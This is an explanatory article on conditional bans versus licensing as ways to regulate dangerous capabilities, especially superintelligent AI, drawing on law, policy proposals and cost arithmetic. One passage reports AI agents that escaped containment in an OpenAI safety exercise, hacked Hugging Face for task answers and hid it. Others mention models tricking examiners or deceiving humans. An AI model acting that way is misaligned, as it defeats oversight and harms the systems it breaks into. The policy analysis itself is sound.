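# Conditional bans and licensing for dangerous capabilities

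## What a conditional ban and a license are

Governments have two common ways to restrict an activity that they consider dangerous but do not want to ban forever. A *conditional ban* forbids everyone from doing it until someone shows that it is safe. *Licensing* forbids anyone from doing it without a license, and gives licenses to those who show that they are safe. Both forbid the activity at first and allow it given evidence of safety, which raises the question of whether the choice between them matters. Legislators have faced this choice over nuclear reactors, new drugs, laboratory work on viruses and the editing of human embryos.

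They now face it over artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban, with conditions for lifting it, on developing AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban, the first prominent American politician to do so according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Other senators were drafting a proposal to let the government block individual models. White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that by mid-September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had urged companies to slow down, and a White House adviser had dismissed the alarm.

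### The vocabulary

A plain *ban* forbids an activity and sets no terms for lifting the ban. One example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which outlaws germ weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed it alongside other arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none lists conditions that would end the treaty if met. Instead, they mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave.

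A conditional ban adds an *exit condition*, something that must be true or must happen before the ban ends. California's law on nuclear power has worked this way since 1976. It bars new plants until, among other things, the California Energy Commission finds that there is a way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. The Commission has never made that finding, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026). A ban can also end in steps. Finke separates a "relaxation condition", which loosens a limit (for example, by raising a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model), from a "termination condition", which ends the limit.

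A *moratorium*, or pause, is a halt meant to be temporary. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, define it as a temporary suspension of something otherwise lawful, ending on a fixed date or when a trigger event occurs, and they conclude that an open-ended moratorium is a contradiction in terms. Scientists working on the H5N1 bird flu virus held a voluntary moratorium in 2012 and 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ordinary usage is looser. When a group of scientists called for a moratorium on starting pregnancies with gene-edited sperm, eggs or embryos, the Los Angeles Times (2019) noted that the proposed stop was temporary but had no firm expiration. California's nuclear ban is still called a moratorium after fifty years, so the label is weak evidence of how long a rule will last.

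A *funding pause* withdraws public money but leaves the activity legal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced one in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause stopped new and continuing grants for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Scientists with other funding could continue, though the government asked them to stop too.

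An *exemption* lets a particular case go ahead while the general ban stays in force. Under the 2014 pause, the head of a federal funding agency could grant an exemption for research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

Licensing makes an activity unlawful without permission and gives permission to named applicants who meet set criteria. The U.S. Code's subchapter *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) makes it unlawful for anyone in the United States to build, own or use a nuclear reactor without a federal license. California therefore has both a conditional ban and a license requirement for the same reactors. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reported that a bill introduced there in early 2026 would have let the state approve next-generation technologies with a recent federal license. The version the governor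 signed in September, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026), ordered only an assessment of nuclear power. A reactor design can still pass the federal review and have no lawful site in California.

*Pre-market approval* is licensing applied to a product. The standard example is new drugs in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call it "approval regulation" and define it as regulation in which the regulator makes the firm test the product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. This veto distinguishes it from the many rules that only require tests. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required certain AI developers to report test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on a regulator's approval.

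That order is close to *notification*, in which a party tells the authorities what it is doing and needs no answer. Some US water-pollution permits work similarly. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes "notice-of-intent" systems, in which an operator informs the agency and may then proceed unless the agency acts to stop the work.

### Six features of any such rule

Licenses go by so many names that the names are a poor basis for comparing them. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, counts certificates, registrations, charters and even some exemptions as "licenses". Biber and Ruhl instead look at what a rule does, and place permits on a spectrum between activities that need no permission and activities for which none is available. They define a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, reviewable in court,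 to do something that a statute otherwise prohibits, so every license in this sense depends on a prohibition.

Six features are enough to describe a conditional ban, a license or a mixture of them.

| Feature | Typical conditional ban | Typical license |
|---|---|---|
| What the law forbids (research, development, sale or use) | A whole class of activity, for everyone | The same class of activity, for anyone without permission |
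| Who can start a review | The legislature or a named public body; a company has nothing to apply for | Any applicant, by filing an application |
| What someone must show | That a general condition holds, such as a solution to a technical problem | That this applicant or product meets set criteria |
| Who decides | The legislature, or a body that the law names | A specialist agency, with appeal to the courts |
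| Class-wide or case-by-case | Class-wide: one decision opens the activity to all | Case-by-case: each decision covers one applicant or product |
| Default outcome if nobody decides | The activity stays unlawful for everyone | The activity stays unlawful for that applicant, while license holders carry on |

It is hard to define what the law should forbid. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a much lower threshold than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires greatly outperforming them. Proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, have a similar problem.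 Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything in particular. A licensing law needs the same definition, since developers have to know whether to apply.

The evidence that ends a ban may have little to do with what the law bans. California's condition concerns waste disposal, so a company cannot satisfy it by proving its reactor safe. Some exit conditions are not findings about safety at all. A March 2026 bill would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Besides its permanent ban, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced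 AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, proposes a vaguer condition, lifting a worldwide halt when humanity has ["justified confidence"](#) that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe.

Policies often mix class-wide rules with case-by-case review. The 2014 funding pause was class-wide, but its exemptions worked case by case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise raises the possibility of exempting one highly secure, closely monitored project from a global halt. As a rule of thumb, Biber and Ruhl favor a general permit when each instance of an activity carries little risk and the instances are much alike, and individual review when the risk is high and the instances vary. Similar reasoning should apply to bans. A class-wide ban loses little by ignoring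 differences between instances if all are about equally dangerous, but it loses a good deal if some are much safer than others.

The default outcome, meaning what happens if officials do nothing, matters because agencies are often slow and legislatures slower. Biber and Ruhl contrast "permitted until prohibited" with "prohibited until permitted". Conditional bans and ordinary licenses both fall in the second category, while the bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 appears to fall in the first. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Although this power can sound like licensing, the release would go ahead if officials did nothing.

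### Two kinds of error

Whoever decides can make a *false approval*, which allows something harmful, or a *false refusal*, which blocks something safe and useful. A stricter rule generally leads to fewer false approvals but more false refusals, and only better evidence reduces both.

A little arithmetic shows how the two trade off. Let $p$ be the probability that an activity is harmful, $H$ the harm if the government allows it and it is, and $B$ the benefit lost if the government refuses it and it is safe. Refusal has the lower expected cost when

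$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm and the benefit would be equal, the government should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. If the harm would be a hundred times the benefit, it should refuse at any probability of harm above about 1%. So people can favor a ban even if they think the harm is improbable, as long as they think it would be very large.

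Under the formula, refusal still has drawbacks, however large $H$ is. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, criticizes strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict activities whose risks are uncertain but possibly serious. Stewart argues that uncertainty alone does not justify a prohibition and that such a rule would reduce social welfare, though regulators should consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before allowing a risky activity. *Precautions & nature* similarly argues that the principle gives guidance only to people who consider some of the risks and ignore the rest. For example, a ban on a new medicine avoids the drug's risks but leaves patients with the disease it could treat.

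In practice, $p$ may be hard to estimate for AI. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators know many of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. For the most advanced AI models, it may be impossible to assign probabilities to the dangers, and there may be dangers that nobody has imagined. Two careful officials could then start from very different values of $p$ and reach opposite decisions, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

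A mistake in a decision about a whole class of activity has wider effects than a mistake about one applicant. A legislature that keeps a class-wide ban too long blocks every safe version of the activity, and if it lifts the ban too soon, it allows everyone to proceed. An agency that decides case by case can correct itself between one applicant and the next. That advantage shrinks if a single mistaken approval can cause a catastrophe.

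### Controlling development and controlling release

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a technology that could cause mass harm, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or carrying out severe cyberattacks. Some of the harm can occur before anyone sells anything, so the stage at which the law applies can matter as much as the choice between a ban and a license.

Virus research is the clearest case of a danger that a rule covering only sales would miss. NIH's 2014 pause followed a series of biosafety incidents at US government laboratories. An altered virus that escapes from a laboratory does damage even though no one has sold it.

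Human gene editing calls for a different line. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organizers of an international summit concluded that basic research, including research on embryos, should go ahead as long as the modified cells were not used to start a pregnancy. They left treatments affecting only the patient to existing regulators. For changes that children would inherit, they called any clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. The feared harm to children and later generations requires a birth, so the organizers could allow laboratory research while opposing clinical use of heritable changes.

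An AI model, like a virus in a lab, can be dangerous before it is released. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails in trials usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that someone will steal it for another use. An unreleased AI model is easier to misuse, since a thief who copies its weights (the numbers from training that make it work) has the model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, for some later modifications, or for operating a large data center where such models are kept. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that developers make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe to release, before development starts. It adds that research itself can be dangerous.

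The American proposals of 2026 fall at different points along this line. The Senate draft would impose a duty to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, but its power to block them applies at release. Sanders and Casar would forbid or pause development itself and have an agency monitor the most advanced systems at every stage. Lorica describes an intermediate rule that would make laboratories evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. Lorica finds this more practical than a pause, at least in principle. The rule would cover even a model that no customer has used, but someone would have to decide when a model is safe enough for that work, and Lorica asks who.

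## The view that the two are the same instrument

Conditional bans and licensing systems both require someone to look at the evidence and decide whether the activity may go ahead. If the same people would apply the same standard to the same evidence in both cases, the name of the rule seems not to matter. On this view, the two are one instrument, which legislators call a ban when nobody has passed the test yet and a license when somebody has. Few people have defended the view at length. Its best version is a reconstruction, not any one author's position, and combines legal writing on permits with debates about AI in which supporters of a ban ended up describing something very like a license.

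### How a ban turns into a license

Licensing laws typically prohibit an activity and then set out how to get permission for it. The US drug statute, for example, forbids anyone to sell a new drug without an approved application. Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit presupposes a prohibition, and they count anything that fits the definition as a permit "regardless of what it is called". Such laws are very common. In *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, they write that American agencies issue millions of permits, which let businesses take "otherwise-prohibited actions".

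The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whose criticism prompted Biber and Ruhl's work, called administrative permitting a "racket", according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. A legislature can forbid an activity and let an agency permit it on whatever terms the agency chooses, and Biber and Ruhl agree that this is an enormous power. Epstein's complaint makes sense only if a licensing requirement is fundamentally a ban.

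A conditional ban can become a licensing system through a series of small changes. Suppose a law forbids training AI models above a certain size until developers can do so safely. The legislature names an agency to decide when that condition is met, and the agency invites developers to submit evidence, since they have most of it. One developer's evidence is good and another's is poor, so the agency lets the first go ahead and tells the second to wait. The law is now a licensing system, and before the first approval it was already one with no licensees, although none of the changes looked like a switch from one instrument to another.

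The steps also work in reverse. An agency that sets a criterion no applicant can meet has in effect imposed a ban that lasts until someone can meet it. Something like this may have happened in China after an open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in AI development. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in a World Economic Forum podcast that some people read China's new regulations as a ban on large language models. Draft regulations the Chinese government published that April would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee.

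Biber and Ruhl's spectrum is compatible with this view. They observe that permits at the extremes look much like exemptions or prohibitions, and that an agency with the right powers can itself declare an activity ineligible for permission. An agency can also issue no permits and decline to prosecute some violations. The ban then works as an informal permit, though people cannot know whether they are safe from prosecution. Still, Biber and Ruhl do not treat the whole spectrum as one instrument. They also do not discuss rules that move along the spectrum, as a conditional ban does when its condition is met and it leaves the prohibition end.

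### One proposal, two names

In AI policy, the closest thing to the equivalence view is what the blogger Scott Alexander called a "Regulatory Pause". His Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* summarizes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. One participant, David Manheim, suggested a monitoring agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency would fast-track small models and trivial new uses of existing ones. It would test *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose ones, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Governments could pause development only until the agency was running.

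Alexander then predicted that such an agency would prevent good things as well as bad ones, as regulators usually do. One main example is San Francisco, where housing officials almost never approve a new building, which prevents widespread bad construction but leaves many people homeless. Alexander's other main example, nuclear power, is overstated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not stop every American plant between 1975 and 2023, since dozens of reactors planned earlier opened in those years. But if AI regulators were nearly as cautious, progress would slow by orders of magnitude or stop. A developer might then notice no difference when the pause ended and licensing began.

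Alexander still distinguished a strict regulator from a ban, and gave reasons for preferring each. Strict regulation might last longer, since many industries stay heavily regulated forever and few people complain, and it might let a little safe progress through. A total stop would be better if a model could trick its examiners into thinking it safe, or could do damage from inside the test environment. Someone who thinks the two are equivalent has to say that these risks depend on how good the examiners are. That is plausible for the trickery but less so for damage from inside the test environment, because the examination itself creates that danger.

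Some advocates of a pause rejected the distinction for a different reason. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause, complained in an email to Alexander that the contrast between a mere pause and a regulatory pause came too much from opponents. Elmore wrote that most people who ask for a pause want a long one, during which safety research might succeed or governments might bring in effective regulation.

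Two years later, Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on the *Statement on Superintelligence* in which the proposed ban was being called licensing within minutes. Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was there to defend the ban. Ball, a former White House adviser, objected that no legislature could define superintelligence without banning many useful systems. Tegmark answered that the law need not define it. Companies would have to show an "FDA for AI" that a powerful system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrow the government, and a company that failed could return with a better case. Ball said this was really "a kind of licensing regime" and not a ban. Tegmark replied that it was very much inspired by the rules for other technologies. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the actual statement.

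Russell had described it in a similar way when the institute launched it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes him as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The same press release quotes Tegmark as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence.

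People defending a proposal tend to describe it in milder words, so their descriptions are weak evidence about what a law would do. The statement the institute asked people to sign sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Tegmark's FDA for AI is a weaker rule because it leaves out the second condition, as drug companies do not have to show that the public wants their drugs. An AI company could try to show an agency that its model is safe, but it could hardly show in a safety file that the public wants superintelligence.

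Another of Ball's arguments supports the equivalence view, though Ball meant it as an objection to bans. Ball said that finding out whether superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it and studying them in a constrained setting, because speculation can't settle the question. Under a ban, only a specially sanctioned group could do this, and Ball feared that group would become a monopoly or a global government cartel. If Ball is right, any ban that lasts until such evidence exists must exempt the people who gather it. An exemption for a named group, on terms the government sets, is very hard to distinguish from a license.

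### Permission as a right and permission as a favor

German administrative law has names for two kinds of rule that can be worded almost identically. A *preventive ban with reservation of permission* covers activities that the legislature considers generally acceptable, such as building a house. It forbids them only so that officials can check each case beforehand, and an applicant who meets the criteria has a right to the permit and can sue for it. A *repressive ban with reservation of exemption* covers activities that the legislature considers generally harmful. Officials may make exceptions, but nobody has a right to one, and an applicant can only ask a court to check that the officials used their discretion properly. Germany's narcotics law treats LSD this way, allowing the authority to permit its use only exceptionally, for research or some other purpose in the public interest.

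The doctrine applies to much more than houses and drugs. Schreiber uses it in *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz* to analyze environmental permits under a 1996 European directive on pollution. The doctrine can also put laws on the same activity into different categories. Under the *Salzburger Sammlungsgesetz 1969*, as published online by JUSLINE, the Austrian state of Salzburg required a permit for public charity collections, left the decision to the authority's free discretion, and gave nobody a right to approval. Germany's 1934 law on collections was also discretionary, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 1966, largely for that reason. The German states' later laws worked as preventive bans.

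This is a problem for an argument based on the structure of statutes, because two laws can both combine a ban with a test for exemption and still differ over whether someone who passes the test is entitled to go ahead. The German distinction applies within both licenses and conditional bans, so it doesn't separate one from the other. Biber and Ruhl count discretion as part of any American permit, so an American license may be less of a right than a German building permit. A conditional ban could require the government to lift it once the condition is met, or only allow the government to do so. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition "not lifted before" its two conditions hold, which makes them necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met.

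The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a rule that is difficult to classify by name alone. It forbids the police to use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. The rule appears in the Act's list of prohibited practices, next to social scoring, which has no authorization procedure. But the police may use the technology where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

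- searching for particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes

A court or an independent authority must authorize each use in advance, after finding it necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

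For a police force with a case, seeking authorization is much like applying for a search warrant. But a member state must first pass a law allowing such authorizations, and it may choose not to. The same article of the Act can therefore operate as a plain ban in one country and as case-by-case permission in another, which makes it a very good example for the equivalence view. However, it is a ban with exemptions. It has no exit condition, because no finding about the accuracy or safety of facial recognition would end the prohibition, so it cannot show that a ban with an exit condition would work like a license.

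### A worked example

A numerical example shows when the two rules give the same answer and when they do not. Suppose a developer's AI model would bring a benefit of 10 and might cause a harm of 1,000. The harm is a hundred times the benefit, so the threshold for refusal is again a risk of about 1%, or exactly 1% if the benefit counts in full even when the harm occurs.

The equivalence view is correct when there is a single developer and the two bodies use the same evidence and the same threshold. If the evidence puts the risk at 0.5%, a body judging a ban's exit condition will lift the ban, and a licensing agency will grant the license. At 5%, both will refuse.

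Suppose there are ten developers, and a conditional ban must be kept or lifted for all of them at once. A developer with a 0.5% risk brings an expected gain of $10 - 5 = 5$, while one with a 5% risk brings an expected loss of $50 - 10 = 40$. The table shows the outcome for three groups of ten, with the expected net benefit in brackets.

| The ten developers | One decision for the whole class | A separate decision on each |
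|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.5%, three at 5% | Bars all ten (0) | Admits seven (+35) |
| Nine at 0.5%, one at 5% | Admits all ten (+5) | Admits nine (+45) |
| Ten at 0.5%, with overlapping benefits | Bars all ten (0) | Admits all ten (−29) |

With seven careful developers and three reckless ones, the average risk is 1.85%. That is above the threshold, so the ban stays and the three reckless developers hold up the other seven. With nine careful developers and one reckless one, the average falls to 0.95%, so the ban ends and the reckless one can proceed too. Separate decisions do better by 35 in the first case and by 40 in the second.

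This advantage depends on the agency being able to tell careful developers from reckless ones. An agency that knows three of the ten are reckless, but not which three, will assign every applicant a risk of 1.85% and refuse them all, which has the same result as the ban. If all seven careful developers pass the agency's tests but each reckless one also has a one-in-five chance of passing, the expected gain drops from 35 to 11. Once that chance exceeds about 29%, keeping the ban is better.

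The last row of the table comes out the other way. All ten developers are careful, but their models do much the same things, so together they bring a benefit of only 20 instead of 100. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%.$$

If the first disaster does all the damage, the total expected harm from all ten developers is about 49, far more than the total benefit of 20. Yet each developer would pass on its own, with a benefit of 10 against an expected harm of 5. An agency that judges each application separately will therefore approve all ten, while a body deciding for the whole class would compare the totals and refuse.

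Refusing everyone is not the best policy either. Suppose the first developer adds a benefit of 10 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so that ten developers add almost exactly 20 in total. The second developer's benefit of 5 only offsets the harm it adds, and every later one does more harm than good. The sensible policy is to admit one or two, which a licensing agency could do if the law let it set a quota or consider the total risk.

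Some permit laws already include such a test. Biber and Ruhl report that under the wetlands provisions of the US Clean Water Act, the government may use a general permit only if the activity poses little risk both in individual cases and cumulatively. They also point out that an agency reviewing applications one by one can combine their information to see the overall effect.

The result also depends on the models failing independently. If all ten shared one flaw, so that either all of them failed or none did, the chance of a disaster would stay at 0.5%. A disaster would still cause a harm of 1,000, so the expected harm would be 5 against a benefit of 20, and admitting them all would be worthwhile.

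### What equivalence requires

The two rules are sure to produce the same result only under some fairly demanding assumptions:

1. They cover the same activity at the same stage, such as development or release.
2. The same body decides, using the same evidence and the same threshold, and it has to decide once the evidence is there.
3. The developers are alike, or the body cannot tell them apart, or both rules let it treat them separately.
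4. One developer's risks and benefits do not depend on how many others are operating, or the body takes the total into account under both rules.
5. Meeting the conditions has the same legal effect, so that permission is either a right under both rules or discretionary under both.
6. The same supervision follows a favorable decision.

A careful drafter could satisfy most of these. The duty to decide is a likely weak point, because many conditional bans give a company nothing to file. Supervision is another. When a ban ends and nothing replaces it, the activity is legal in the same way as an activity covered by one of Biber and Ruhl's exemptions. They describe an exemption as a safe harbor, meaning that the agency cannot single out a qualifying project and regulate it. Even a very general permit leaves the agency that power. A conditional ban therefore resembles licensing much more closely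 if the law also assigns someone to supervise the activity after the ban ends.

The assumption about the deciding body may matter most, and it applies as much when comparing two licensing systems as when comparing a license with a ban. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. Ball would not have supported the law but was not worried about the outcome, expecting the Court to vote nine to zero that the model was not likely to do so. If a panel of union representatives and other interested groups voted instead on whether the model might eliminate jobs or do some vaguer harm, they might well block a model that Ball thought good for the world. Both laws would be licensing laws, but they could differ more from each other than either does from a ban.

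## The case for a ban with conditions for lifting it

Supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence can accept that licensing also bans unlicensed work and still think the choice between the two matters. They want the decision to depend on facts about the whole field and the public, which no developer could supply in a license application. The October 2025 statement is the best-known example. It calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with broad agreement among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition.

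A company could help to meet the first condition but could not meet it alone. Even if its safety research were excellent, there would be no consensus until scientists elsewhere, many of them working for rivals, had examined and accepted it. The condition also covers what everyone else would do once the ban ended. If one laboratory had a reliable way to control a superintelligence and another ignored that method, scientists could hardly agree that the work "will be done safely".

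A company also could not supply the second condition, public buy-in, although it could try to win people over. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement and used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo remembers hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person) or an angry public would not let it build the technology.

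The public should be asked because whether a risk is worth taking depends on how much people care about the possible harms and benefits. Scientists know more than other people about how likely the harm is, but they have no special authority over how much it matters. Individual consent is also harder to get. A patient can turn down a new drug, but nobody could opt out of the consequences if a company lost control of a superintelligence. The institute's own polling, which thezvi reports, found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% favored the status quo. That is good evidence that the ban would be popular, but it doesn't establish how much public support would be enough for a government to lift it.

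Supporters disagree about how much the ban would stop today. The open letter of March 2023 called for a halt of at least six months to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. thezvi declined to sign that letter but signed the 2025 statement, reading it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On this reading, people who think superintelligence is far off should expect the ban to have almost no effect for many years.

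### Why forbid development, and for everyone

Supporters think a check at release comes too late. Sanders's main example is an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. As Axios describes it, more than a thousand AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

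The incident is a good argument for controlling AI before release, but a license can do that too, as licenses to build nuclear reactors do. It also happened during a safety exercise, the sort of test a licensing agency would demand. Supporters of a ban therefore need a stronger claim, that some systems are too dangerous even to build and test under supervision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes that claim. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, no applicant should get a license, and taking applications only creates chances to approve one by mistake.

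A ban may also be easier to enforce than a set of licenses, if the law draws its line at something inspectors can count. One part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more computing operations, reports Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would take

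$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15}} = 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{years}$$

to do that much work. A developer in any hurry therefore needs thousands of chips. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would take about twelve days, and a cluster of that size is expensive and fairly hard to hide.

This matters most between countries that do not trust each other. Under a flat ban, one government only has to find out whether another is hosting a training run above the limit. If licenses are available, it may find such a run, learn that the other government approved it, and then have to decide whether to trust that government's examiners.

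*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of MIRI's proposal, takes this approach. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it would be difficult to verify compliance, and particularly to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. This is partly because the agreement would let people keep using today's safe applications, so data centers would stay on and inspectors would have to work out whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one. Better training methods would also let developers reach the same abilities with less computation, so the limit would have to fall over time, and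 smaller runs are easier to hide.

Another weakness is that a ban in one country would not bind the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. Sanders wants to negotiate with other countries. In an interview with Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, he pointed out that Ronald Reagan had agreed a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Some company leaders might welcome a common rule. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier Sanders bill, cites statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that they would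 support slowing down if others did too. But the same week that Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Another argument is implicit in the position, though its supporters rarely spell it out. A licensing agency has a queue of applicants. A developer that has spent billions on a model loses money every week it waits, so it will press the agency for an answer, while the people who would suffer from a bad approval are mostly unaware of the case. Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the agency wrongly approves 5% of the dangerous models it examines, and that its mistakes are independent. After twenty dangerous models, the chance that it has let at least one through is

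$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A body that makes one decision for the whole class, with the same error rate, takes the 5% risk only once. That is a large advantage if a single dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but the advantage mostly disappears if the harms are smaller and add up, because one mistaken decision to lift the ban allows all twenty models.

Companies would still lobby under a ban, but they would lobby the legislature instead of the agency, and the legislature could reconsider the ban every year. Each company would have somewhat less reason to pay for the lobbying, since lifting the ban would help its rivals as much as itself. But the field has only a handful of very rich companies, and they could easily share the cost.

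The last argument is that a ban shifts the burden of proof from each company to the whole field. A license applicant has to show that its own model is safe, and it can keep its methods secret from competitors. Under a class-wide ban, nobody can go ahead until the field has solved the problem, so a company with a good safety method gains by publishing it. The drawback is that every company benefits from the solution whether or not it helped pay for it, so some will wait for the others.

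The sponsors of the American bill present it as a way to hold companies to promises they have already made. Their September announcement quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their safeguards failed to keep up with their models. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry", as Roll Call reported. This is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but most of those other industries are regulated through licenses rather than bans.

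### What would end each halt

The main proposals differ a good deal in what they would stop and what would have to happen before work could start again.

| Proposal | What it would halt | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, at the earliest |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, permanent part | Superintelligence, and any system with a listed "precursor" trait | Only a new law |
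| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, temporary part | Work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations | A fully staffed federal department with clear rules |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers | New laws that meet a list of aims and expressly end the moratorium |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | AI development that can proceed without catastrophic risks |

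Only the 2025 statement and MIRI's agreement make safety itself the condition for lifting a ban. The permanent part of the Sanders and Casar bill has no exit condition, so even the consensus and buy-in that the statement asks for would not lift it. The temporary part would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, Stan reports. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. The pause would therefore mainly stop companies from racing ahead while the government sets up a licensing system.

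How much this improves safety depends on the department. A president could end the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty, without any new evidence about whether AI is safe. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so an administration like the present one might well choose lenient rules.

The bill's two parts also interact in an awkward way. The permanent ban extends to systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining by whether they "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

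- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify the system's own functions

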